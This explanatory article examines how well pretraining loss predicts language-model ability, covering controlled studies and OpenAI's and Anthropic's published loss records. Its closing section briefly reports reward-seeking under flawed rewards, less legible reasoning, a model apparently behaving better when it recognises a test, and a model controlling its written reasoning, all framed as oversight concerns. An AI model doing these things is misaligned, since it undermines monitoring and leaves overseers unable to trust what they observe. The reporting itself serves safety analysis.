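The fourth choice is to pretrain with a window of 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192. Most of these choices do little harm alone. A sliding window lowered the HELMET score by 1.1 points in a model without grouped-query attention, but by 9 points on average in models with it. More training on long text didn't remove the differences, and the worst design scored lower after 50 billion tokens of such training than the Llama 3 design did after 1 billion.

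The percentages for loss are low partly because the experiment compared such similar models. Their losses were close together, so differences in loss couldn't explain much. Loss would probably be a better guide to long-context ability if the comparison also included much smaller and much larger models. Developers still can't use it to predict which of two similar designs will handle long documents.

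On short text, architecture seems to matter much less. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) compared a Llama model with a Mamba model, which replaces attention with a running summary of the text so far. Each had about 420 million parameters. After training on C4, Llama's average loss on the correct answers to five tests was 4.78 and Mamba's was 4.75. After training on text from the Pile, Llama's was 4.68 and Mamba's was 4.70. These tests have short questions, so the result doesn't conflict with the failures on long documents.

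Developers can detect such a failure early by extending the context of a copy of the partly trained model. Bertsch and colleagues did this for two designs at several points in a longer run, and the design that was ahead after 140 billion tokens was still ahead after 2 trillion. After the extension, developers can measure LongPPL, a version of perplexity that counts only tokens whose prediction requires distant text. In these experiments, LongPPL agreed closely with the HELMET scores.

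### Different weights behind the same predictions

Many different settings of a network's weights can produce the same predictions. Which setting a model has makes no difference if developers use only its predictions. But fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, starts from the weights, so two models that predict equally well before fine-tuning can have different abilities afterward.

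Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, demonstrated this with artificial text. They generated the text from a random grammar, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196 nats. Their models filled in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one. They trained one model normally and another with an added objective meant to make it less useful for other tasks. For comparison, they used a table of the true probabilities. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify grammatical categories from each model's internal activations or from the table.

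| Source of the classifier's input | Loss (nats) | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained model | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Deliberately impaired model | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The table had a perfect loss but the worst accuracy. The normal model's activations evidently held useful information about the grammar that a classifier couldn't easily extract from the probabilities.

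The impaired model shows only that such weights exist, because nobody would train a model that way in practice. But Liu and colleagues also found differences between normally trained models. Accuracy kept rising after the loss had stopped falling, and larger models scored 2.0 to 6.9 points higher than smaller ones with almost the same loss. The better models were flatter, meaning that small changes to their weights raised the loss less. The researchers observed all this very close to the lowest possible loss, which they considered out of reach for real large-scale text.

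### Weight decay

More recent evidence comes from models trained on real text to predict the next token. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied the weight decay. The table shows three of their models, each with 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 210 billion tokens.

| Weight decay | Validation loss (nats) | Mean accuracy on five tests before fine-tuning |
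|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6088 | 61% |
| 0.3 | 2.6208 | 60% |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | 56% |

Before fine-tuning, the models with lower loss were more accurate. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on six sets of problems with worked solutions. Afterward, both models with more weight decay did better than the one with a weight decay of 0.1, and the model with 0.3 did best. The loss of the base models didn't predict which would learn most from fine-tuning.

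The same study included four groups of models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. In three of them, a weight decay of 0.5 or 0.6 gave the lowest loss, but 1.0 gave the best performance after fine-tuning. In the largest models, with 4 billion parameters, 1.0 was best for both, though the researchers tried only three values at that size.

The reason more weight decay helps is less certain. Linear probes could identify the topic and sentiment of a text more accurately from the activations of models with more weight decay. These models also had a smaller gap between training and validation loss. Either property might make a model easier to adapt, but Han and colleagues point out that this evidence is only correlational. They also found that, overall, models with lower loss tended to perform better after fine-tuning, and they expect that in very large or long-trained models, the benefit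 of lower loss may outweigh the benefit of easier adaptation.

### Long training

Training a model on more text can improve the base model but make it worse after fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal et al., 2025) reports this for OLMo-1B, a model with public checkpoints. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. But after fine-tuning to follow instructions, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens did about 3% worse on an instruction-following test than the one from 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on science questions.

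The benefit that fine-tuning wiped out was probably small. According to the corrected Chinchilla formula, increasing the training text from 2.3 to 3 trillion tokens lowers the loss of a 1-billion-parameter model by only about 0.006 nats. A slight increase in the damage from fine-tuning would outweigh that gain.

To find the cause, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens of C4 and added random noise to their weights. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models that had trained for longer, so as training length increased, the noisy models' perplexity first fell and then rose. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had the same effect. Choosing the best learning rate for each model prevented the decline in performance on some tasks but not on others.

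*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) attributes the problem to the falling learning rate, not to the amount of text alone. The two are hard to separate in OLMo-1B because the rate falls as training continues. SmolLM3-3B, however, trained at a constant learning rate for most of its run. Its sensitivity to noise stayed flat during that time and rose sharply when the rate began to fall. The damage from fine-tuning increased at the same point.

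This can't easily explain all the earlier results. In the experiments with small models, the learning rate fell to zero in every run, but longer training still made the models more fragile. Longer runs did include more steps at a low learning rate, so both explanations could be partly right. Rofin and colleagues also say that their evidence doesn't prove causation. If they are right, the lower learning rate that usually reduces validation loss near the end of a run also makes the model easier to damage.

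In four models with 1 billion parameters, Rofin and colleagues found that fine-tuning with a lower learning rate preserved more of the original abilities at the same fine-tuning loss. They also suggest shortening the period of falling learning rates in pretraining.

It isn't clear how much of this applies to larger models. Springer and colleagues saw no decline in OLMo-7B up to 3 trillion tokens, which is about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for OLMo-1B. If the ratio is what matters, OLMo-7B would reach the same point at about 21 trillion tokens.

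A developer can test for both weight-decay effects and overtraining by fine-tuning several checkpoints, each with several learning rates. The developer should score the fine-tuned models on both the new task and the original validation text, since a model can improve on one while getting worse on the other. Adding noise to the weights and measuring the rise in loss is a quicker check for fragility and needs no further training.

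### Training data and loss-to-loss curves

The training corpus affects how much a given validation loss says about other text. To measure this, Mayilvahanan and colleagues plotted losses on different texts against each other for over 6,000 checkpoints. Most of the points followed this formula:

L_task = K × (L_val − E_val)^κ + E_task

L_val is the loss on validation text, and L_task is the loss on the correct answers to test questions. E_val and E_task are estimates of the lowest validation and task losses that models trained on a particular corpus can reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. If κ is 1 and K is 1.5, reducing validation loss by 0.1 lowers task loss by 0.15. If another corpus has the same κ but a K of 0.5, the same reduction lowers task loss by 0.05.

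Changing the corpus moved the curve substantially. Changing the architecture or tokenizer usually moved it only a little, and changing model size, context length or optimizer settings had almost no effect. The table compares three Llama models with 417 million parameters, each after about 8 billion training tokens.

| Training corpus | Mean loss on five validation texts | Mean loss on answers, five tests | Loss on MMLU answers | Mean loss on answers, other four tests |
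|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 4.49 |
| C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 4.65 |
| The Pile, copyrighted text removed | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 | 4.74 |

The FineWeb-Edu and C4 models have the same average validation loss, but their losses on the answers differ by 0.74. The Pile model has the lowest validation loss and still does much worse on the answers than the FineWeb-Edu model.

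Most of the gap between the FineWeb-Edu and C4 models comes from MMLU, perhaps because FineWeb-Edu's educational pages contain more text that resembles exams. Without MMLU, the gap shrinks to about 0.16, and the C4 model is better on two of the four remaining tests, HellaSwag and PIQA. A Mamba model trained on FineWeb-Edu has a mean loss of 4.32 on those four tests, 0.17 lower than the Llama model. For this one pair of models, architecture mattered as much as the choice between FineWeb-Edu and C4. The position of the whole curves is stronger evidence that data matters more than architecture.

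Mayilvahanan and colleagues' finding that optimizer settings hardly matter doesn't contradict the results on weight decay, because they compared only two weight decay values, 0.033 and 0.1, and did not fine-tune their models.

A developer who changes the corpus should therefore measure the loss on several kinds of text and on the correct answers to relevant questions. Measuring at several checkpoints shows whether the new corpus changed the results across all of them or whether one checkpoint happened to do well.

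### Models trained on molecules

Chemistry offers a test outside ordinary language. Chemists can write molecules as strings of symbols, such as CCO for ethanol, and train models to fill in masked symbols. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained such models with up to 204 million parameters and used them to predict molecular properties in 36 tasks.

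More parameters, more data and longer training all lowered the loss. Larger models usually predicted the properties better too. More data helped up to about 2.7 billion tokens, after which the benefit shrank or reversed. Longer training was the least useful. For a model with 4.9 million parameters, performance soon stopped improving with fine-tuning and tended to get worse with linear probes. With probes, lower loss coincided with worse results on 26 of the 36 tasks.

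The loss on the test molecules fell too, so a mismatch between the training and test molecules doesn't explain this. Predicting a missing symbol apparently requires partly different information from predicting a property such as activity against HIV. Flatness had tracked performance in the experiments with artificial text, but it didn't identify the best checkpoints here either.

These results are a poor guide to the size of the problem in ordinary language models. The small model trained on 42 billion tokens four times over, or about 35,000 tokens per parameter, more than ten times the ratio for OLMo-1B. Also, two thirds of the tasks concern quantum-chemical properties, so their results may not be independent.

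### The differences beside the general trend

Most of these effects are small compared with the difference between a weak model and a strong one. When Huang and colleagues compared 31 public models, scores were typically 3.1 points off the line relating them to loss. The 2 to 3% that OLMo-1B lost through longer training is of similar size. A difference of that size could still change which checkpoint a developer should use.

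Differences in how well models adapt can easily outweigh small differences in loss. Chen and colleagues estimated that 0.05 nats corresponds to 1 to 2 points of accuracy in their small models. By that estimate, the 0.012 nats between the models with weight decay of 0.1 and 0.3 corresponds to less than half a point, so even a modest difference in how well they adapt could reverse their order in accuracy.

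Long-context ability is the clearest exception. Similar models trained on the same text differed by 26.5 points on HELMET, far more than their small differences in loss would suggest. Changing the corpus can also greatly affect scores on particular tests, as the MMLU results show. In both cases, a developer needs to test the ability directly, even when one model's loss is clearly lower.

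## Comparing loss across model generations and companies

Over several years, a company changes the size, corpus, tokenizer, architecture and post-training of its models, often several at once. This makes its record of losses harder to interpret than the controlled studies, which changed one or two of these and held the rest fixed. OpenAI published such a record in November 2026, and Anthropic did so in December.

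### OpenAI's record

Pachocki's record covers 13 models, which OpenAI scored as base models on the same held-out code from its own codebase. The table's figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the others come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The last column converts each loss into a typical probability for the true token (the geometric mean), assuming the losses are in nats per token, the unit Raschka describes.

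| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the true token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 40% |
| o1 | 0.904 | 40% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

Pachocki says that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68. In that range, the typical probability a model assigns to the true token would be about one half.

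The link to mathematics is weaker evidence than a loss threshold from a controlled study. Du and colleagues found their thresholds by comparing many models trained on the same corpus. In OpenAI's sequence, loss, post-training and release date all advanced together, so the breakthrough in mathematics would correlate with any of them. Pachocki also matched abilities to losses after the fact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear where on this scale. The forecast for 0.70 to 0.68 specifies a loss level in advance but no particular ability, so it is hard to test.

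OpenAI concedes that the held-out set is small, according to thezvi. The age of the code also affects the comparison. If engineers wrote it recently, it uses software libraries that didn't exist when OpenAI trained GPT-3.5, which would raise the early models' losses and exaggerate the improvement since. If the code is old, later training corpora have had more time to accumulate copies of it, or newer programs that reuse parts of it. Pachocki gives GPT-3.5's loss for OpenAI's "current main evaluation dataset", which suggests that the company has changed its main set at some point and rescored older models.

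If language models wrote part of the held-out code, that would also skew the comparison. A model tends to predict the output of a closely related model well, so the models most similar to those that wrote the code would have a lower loss on it without being any better at predicting code written by people. OpenAI could check for this by reporting a separate loss for files that people wrote before language models were used to write code.

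### The faster decline in 2026

The loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, and began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3. Cotra and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the record, leaving out the unreleased model. In their fit, the loss fell by 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other ways of fitting the trend give a factor between about four and ten.

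The slower rate doesn't describe any particular year well. The loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released within a few months of each other, and then stayed nearly flat apart from GPT-4.5. A straight line through these losses shows a slow, steady decline that didn't happen. The faster rate covers only the models from February to November 2026.

If the loss continued to fall by 0.156 a year from GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761, it would reach 0.70 in about five months and 0.68 in about six. At 0.022 a year, it would take nearly three years to reach 0.70. The two rates give very different forecasts for 2027, although nine months of data can't show how long the faster one will last.

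Scaling laws alone would not predict an acceleration. In the formula for the final loss, each doubling of model size or training text lowers the loss by less than the one before, so steady growth in compute produces a slowing decline. A faster decline requires faster growth in compute, better training methods and data, or a held-out set that happens to suit the newer models. OpenAI's chart has dates on its horizontal axis. Raschka would like to see training compute there instead, which would help to separate the effect of faster compute growth from the other two causes.

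Better methods seem to be an important cause of lower loss at Anthropic. According to 机器之心, its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, in many cases far fewer. These include models that were the most capable of their time. So a company can lower its loss considerably without a record-breaking training run.

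### Changed tokenizers, a small sample and more code

OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, increasing the vocabulary from about 100,000 tokens to about 200,000. thezvi mentions a concern that the published losses may not be corrected for this. Without a correction, GPT-4o's loss would look too high compared with GPT-4's, because the larger vocabulary has longer tokens.

If the new tokens are 5% longer on OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal 0.861 on GPT-4's scale, and the reported losses would understate the improvement by about 0.04. The decline before 2026 would be steeper than it looks, and the later acceleration smaller. But the change of tokenizer can't explain the fall in 2026 itself unless OpenAI switched again to shorter tokens. Reporting bits per byte would remove most of this uncertainty.

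The small sample is a less serious problem for the overall trend. In the measurements on C4, separate samples of 100,000 tokens would vary by about 0.04 nats, while OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.15 nats from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Code may vary more than web text, but OpenAI scored every model on the same files, which cancels much of the sampling error. Chance is also unlikely to have lowered the loss of one new model after another. But the difference of 0.002 nats between o1 and o3 is too small to interpret.

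A small set can still be unrepresentative in a way that favours newer models. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of the measurement. Among other criticisms, he argues that developers now emphasise code more in training, so loss measured on code may improve faster than general ability.

The scaling formula shows roughly how this could happen. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, tripling the training text reduces the loss caused by limited data by about a third. If code follows a similar rule, raising its share of the corpus from 10% to 30% would reduce the data-related loss on code by about a third, while the loss on other text could rise. OpenAI could test for this by publishing the same models' losses on web pages, books and scientific papers. Without those figures, its record is better evidence of progress in predicting code than of general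 progress.

### Anthropic's record

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. The table below gives the losses and capability scores that 机器之心 reports from it. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, the original index combines many benchmarks into a single scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

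| Model | Date | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 | |
| Claude 3 Opus | early 2024 | 0.295 | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 | |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
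| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that Anthropic and OpenAI each measure loss on their own data and in their own units. So although Anthropic's losses are about a third of OpenAI's, its models don't necessarily predict text three times as well. The difference in units alone could account for the gap. If OpenAI's tokens averaged four bytes of code, a loss of 0.904 nats per token would be 0.326 bits per byte, close to Anthropic's early figures. One company's code may also be more repetitive than the other's.

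oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, says that only the slopes are comparable. Even that is too generous if it means the yearly fall in each company's own units, since changing the unit changes the slope by the same factor. Percentages avoid this problem. From GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's loss fell by 16%, and from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's fell by 15%. Both periods run from the middle of 2024 to the autumn of 2026. If the companies' best internal models take the place of the released ones, both declines are about 19%.

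The close agreement may be partly a coincidence. The irreducible part of the loss probably differs between the two sets of code. If so, equal percentage declines in the total loss would mean unequal percentage declines in the part that models can still reduce.

How much Anthropic's progress accelerated depends on whether one counts its internal models. Its loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by about 0.023 a year from then until Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. The internal models improved by 0.013 in the three months from August to November, a rate of about 0.05 a year. Techkoll reports that METR's researchers concluded that Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. They attribute part of this difference to the years before 2026, when OpenAI's loss had a long plateau while Anthropic's kept falling.

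### Equal losses with different scores

The three Claude Sonnet models in the table have the same loss, but their capability scores rise from 130 to 140.5. The scores of OpenAI's models differ even more, from 127 for GPT-4o to 142.5 for o1 and 149 for o3, although their losses differ by at most 0.002. Both o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

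GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but scores 12 points lower. Kaplan uses this pair to argue that loss can rank models in the wrong order. The same data also give some support to loss, because between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, neither of which is a reasoning model, the one with the lower loss scores 10 points higher. The figures are consistent with better pretraining and better post-training both raising the score, with GPT-4.5 having better pretraining and o3 better post-training.

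Small differences between Anthropic's recent models are equally hard to interpret. The internal model from August has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scores 1.6 points lower. Comparisons between the companies' scores also need care, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public versions.

### Why base-model loss misses post-training

Developers measure these losses at the end of pretraining, so they do not reflect any later reinforcement learning. Two products built from the same base model share its loss, even if one has had a hundred times as much post-training.

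Suppose a base model solves a type of programming problem in 5% of attempts. In reinforcement learning, the developer has the model attempt many such problems, runs its programs against tests, and adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Afterwards the model might succeed 60% of the time. It may have learned little new about programming, but it now regularly uses methods it used only occasionally before.

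Reasoning models also gain from the text they write before answering, a method called chain-of-thought reasoning. A model that can't multiply two large numbers in a single prediction may get the right result if it first writes down the partial products. A loss test doesn't allow this, because the model must immediately assign probabilities to the next token of an existing text. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce a model's perplexity.

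Progress on independent measures of ability sped up while OpenAI's loss plateaued. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared how well eight kinds of curve predicted later results on four measures. For three of the measures (the Epoch index, the length of tasks that models can complete, and a mathematics index), separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models described the data best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast.

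The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML test, did not accelerate. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning has focused less on such conditions, though the data include only about a year of models from before the change. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers automatically. Post-training may therefore add less in fields where answers are hard to check.

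### Progress at a fixed loss

The company records contain too few models to show how quickly post-training adds ability when loss is held constant. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates this using models whose weights anyone can download. It includes every reasoning model with both a score on the Epoch index and an available base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for Ivanov's machine. The 19 models have 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters and were released between January 2025 and July 2026.

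He measured the base models' losses on text from after every model's training data ended, so the models can't have trained on it, and adjusted them for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted a linear formula:

capability score = a + b × loss of the base model + c × release date of the finished model

The constant c, the yearly gain in score for models with the same loss, is estimated at 6.9 points, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. A reasoning model should therefore score about 7 points higher than one released a year earlier and built on an equally good base model. The formula explains 90% of the variation in scores.

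The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52%, with an interval from 35% to 75%. By this estimate, about half of the progress would have continued if base models had stopped improving.

Ivanov's study also bears on the objection about code. He measured loss on three collections of text (web, code and miscellaneous), each made up of three datasets. The three losses were strongly correlated across models, and the estimate of 52% hardly depended on which collection he used. Loss on code is therefore less likely to be misleading in general, but the study doesn't show that OpenAI's particular code is representative, or that OpenAI increased its share of code no faster than the developers of open models did. Losses on single datasets agreed less well, which is an argument for measuring loss on several.

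The estimate is uncertain despite the close fit. Newer models usually have lower losses, so the effect of loss is hard to separate from the effect of time with only 19 models. The date is also a proxy for everything else that changed over those 18 months, including longer reasoning during use and training aimed at popular benchmarks. The result sometimes changed more when Ivanov varied the method more drastically, for example by using models from a single developer, but 52% was still within the error bars of every variant.

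The three Claude Sonnet models improved by 10.5 points in eight months, or about 16 a year, more than twice Ivanov's rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the first Claude model with extended reasoning, so the gain includes the one-off jump that came with that method. Ivanov compares reasoning models only with each other, so his rate excludes this jump. It is therefore a better guide to steady improvement than to the effect of the next training method.

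### Why the capability indices kept their old trend

If OpenAI's base models began to improve seven times as fast in February 2026, its products' scores on capability tests might also be expected to improve faster. According to Techkoll, METR found no such acceleration in either the Epoch index or its own capability index. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the method for METR's index.

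Three of those researchers proposed an explanation in a METR research note of 5 December. They think models also differ in how effectively they use many output tokens, for instance to plan, try several approaches and correct mistakes. Progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss hardly changes. Models can write freely before answering in both indices, so the scores reflect progress in both the base model and this skill, and the balance between the two has shifted over time at OpenAI.

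Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's index score rose by 16 points in both 2025 and 2026. In 2025, 2 points came from better base models and 14 from better use of output tokens, while in 2026 the contributions were 10 and 6. Loss would fall much faster in 2026, but the index would rise at the same rate. METR presents the explanation as a hypothesis in a note that went through less review than its reports.

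The timing of earlier changes gives the hypothesis some support. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist separates the Epoch index by company. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects the cause was the same change in training, made later. OpenAI's faster progress clearly began while the loss was flat.

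Other explanations are possible. The relationship between the index and the loss isn't fixed, so a fall of 0.1 in loss might correspond to many index points at one level and few at another. If OpenAI's held-out code suits its newest models unusually well, there may be less acceleration to explain. Scoring models from both periods with a strict limit on output tokens would test the hypothesis. If METR's researchers are right, the 2026 models should show much larger gains under that limit than in the ordinary tests.

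### Loss as a basis for shared limits

Pachocki wants developers to use loss beyond research, together with other measurements, to set a series of shared limits. Each developer would promise to stay below a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. He worries that AI systems may soon speed up the development of their successors beyond what people can oversee. Kaplan shares this concern but doubts that loss is a suitable basis for the limits.

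According to 机器之心's summary, OpenAI argues that a single loss figure reflects many abilities, including some that nobody has thought to test, and that loss keeps falling after models have reached the top scores on a benchmark. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so a limit on loss would take effect before the stage that may give a model dangerous skills or habits.

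Developers look for misconduct partly by reading the reasoning a model writes down. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing any reasoning, which leaves less to monitor. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat less legible. Another argument for limiting pretraining is that it would directly slow this trend.

Kaplan considers loss a much better indicator of ability than training compute, the measure current laws use. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models fall below that threshold. Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the forefront without ever exceeding it in a single run.

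Kaplan's first objection is that loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. A limit between 0.876 and 0.902 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Ivanov roughly estimates that a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress in open models. The slowdown might be smaller, since developers would presumably move money and staff from pretraining to post-training. But the objection applies mainly to limits based on loss alone, and OpenAI's proposal includes other measurements.

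The second objection is that developers could manipulate the loss they report. Customers pay for useful answers, not low loss, so a company would lose little by making its loss look worse than it should. To make a capability score look worse, it would have to sell a weaker product or lie about its tests. The reported loss could also end up too high without deliberate fraud, because a company under a limit on loss would have less reason to choose methods that lower it.

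Kaplan's third objection is that a limit could make models less safe by pushing companies towards smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning. A badly designed reward can teach a model to seek high reward by any means, and Anthropic uses thousands of training environments in which such mistakes can occur. In its automated tests, misaligned behaviour was rarer in models with stronger pretraining. The scores, where lower is better, were 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

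Four models from one company are weak evidence for such a general claim, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most signs of recognising that it was being tested, and may have behaved better for that reason. On monitoring, he concedes that Claude Mythos 5.1 controls its written reasoning on request better than earlier models did, but he expects monitor models to improve along with the models they watch.

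Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and add three measurements: general capability after post-training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Both companies have agreed to let independent evaluators work inside them with access to unreleased models. Kaplan also supports waiting some days after a model finishes training before using it to develop further models.

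Either plan would need a way to apply one limit to several companies. A loss of 0.25 doesn't mean the same thing on Anthropic's code as on OpenAI's, so the companies can't use one number as a shared limit. Each could set limits relative to its own earlier models, and thezvi considers progress within one model family the most important thing to track at first. Evaluators inside the companies could also score every base model on the same new text in bits per byte, much as Ivanov did with the open models.
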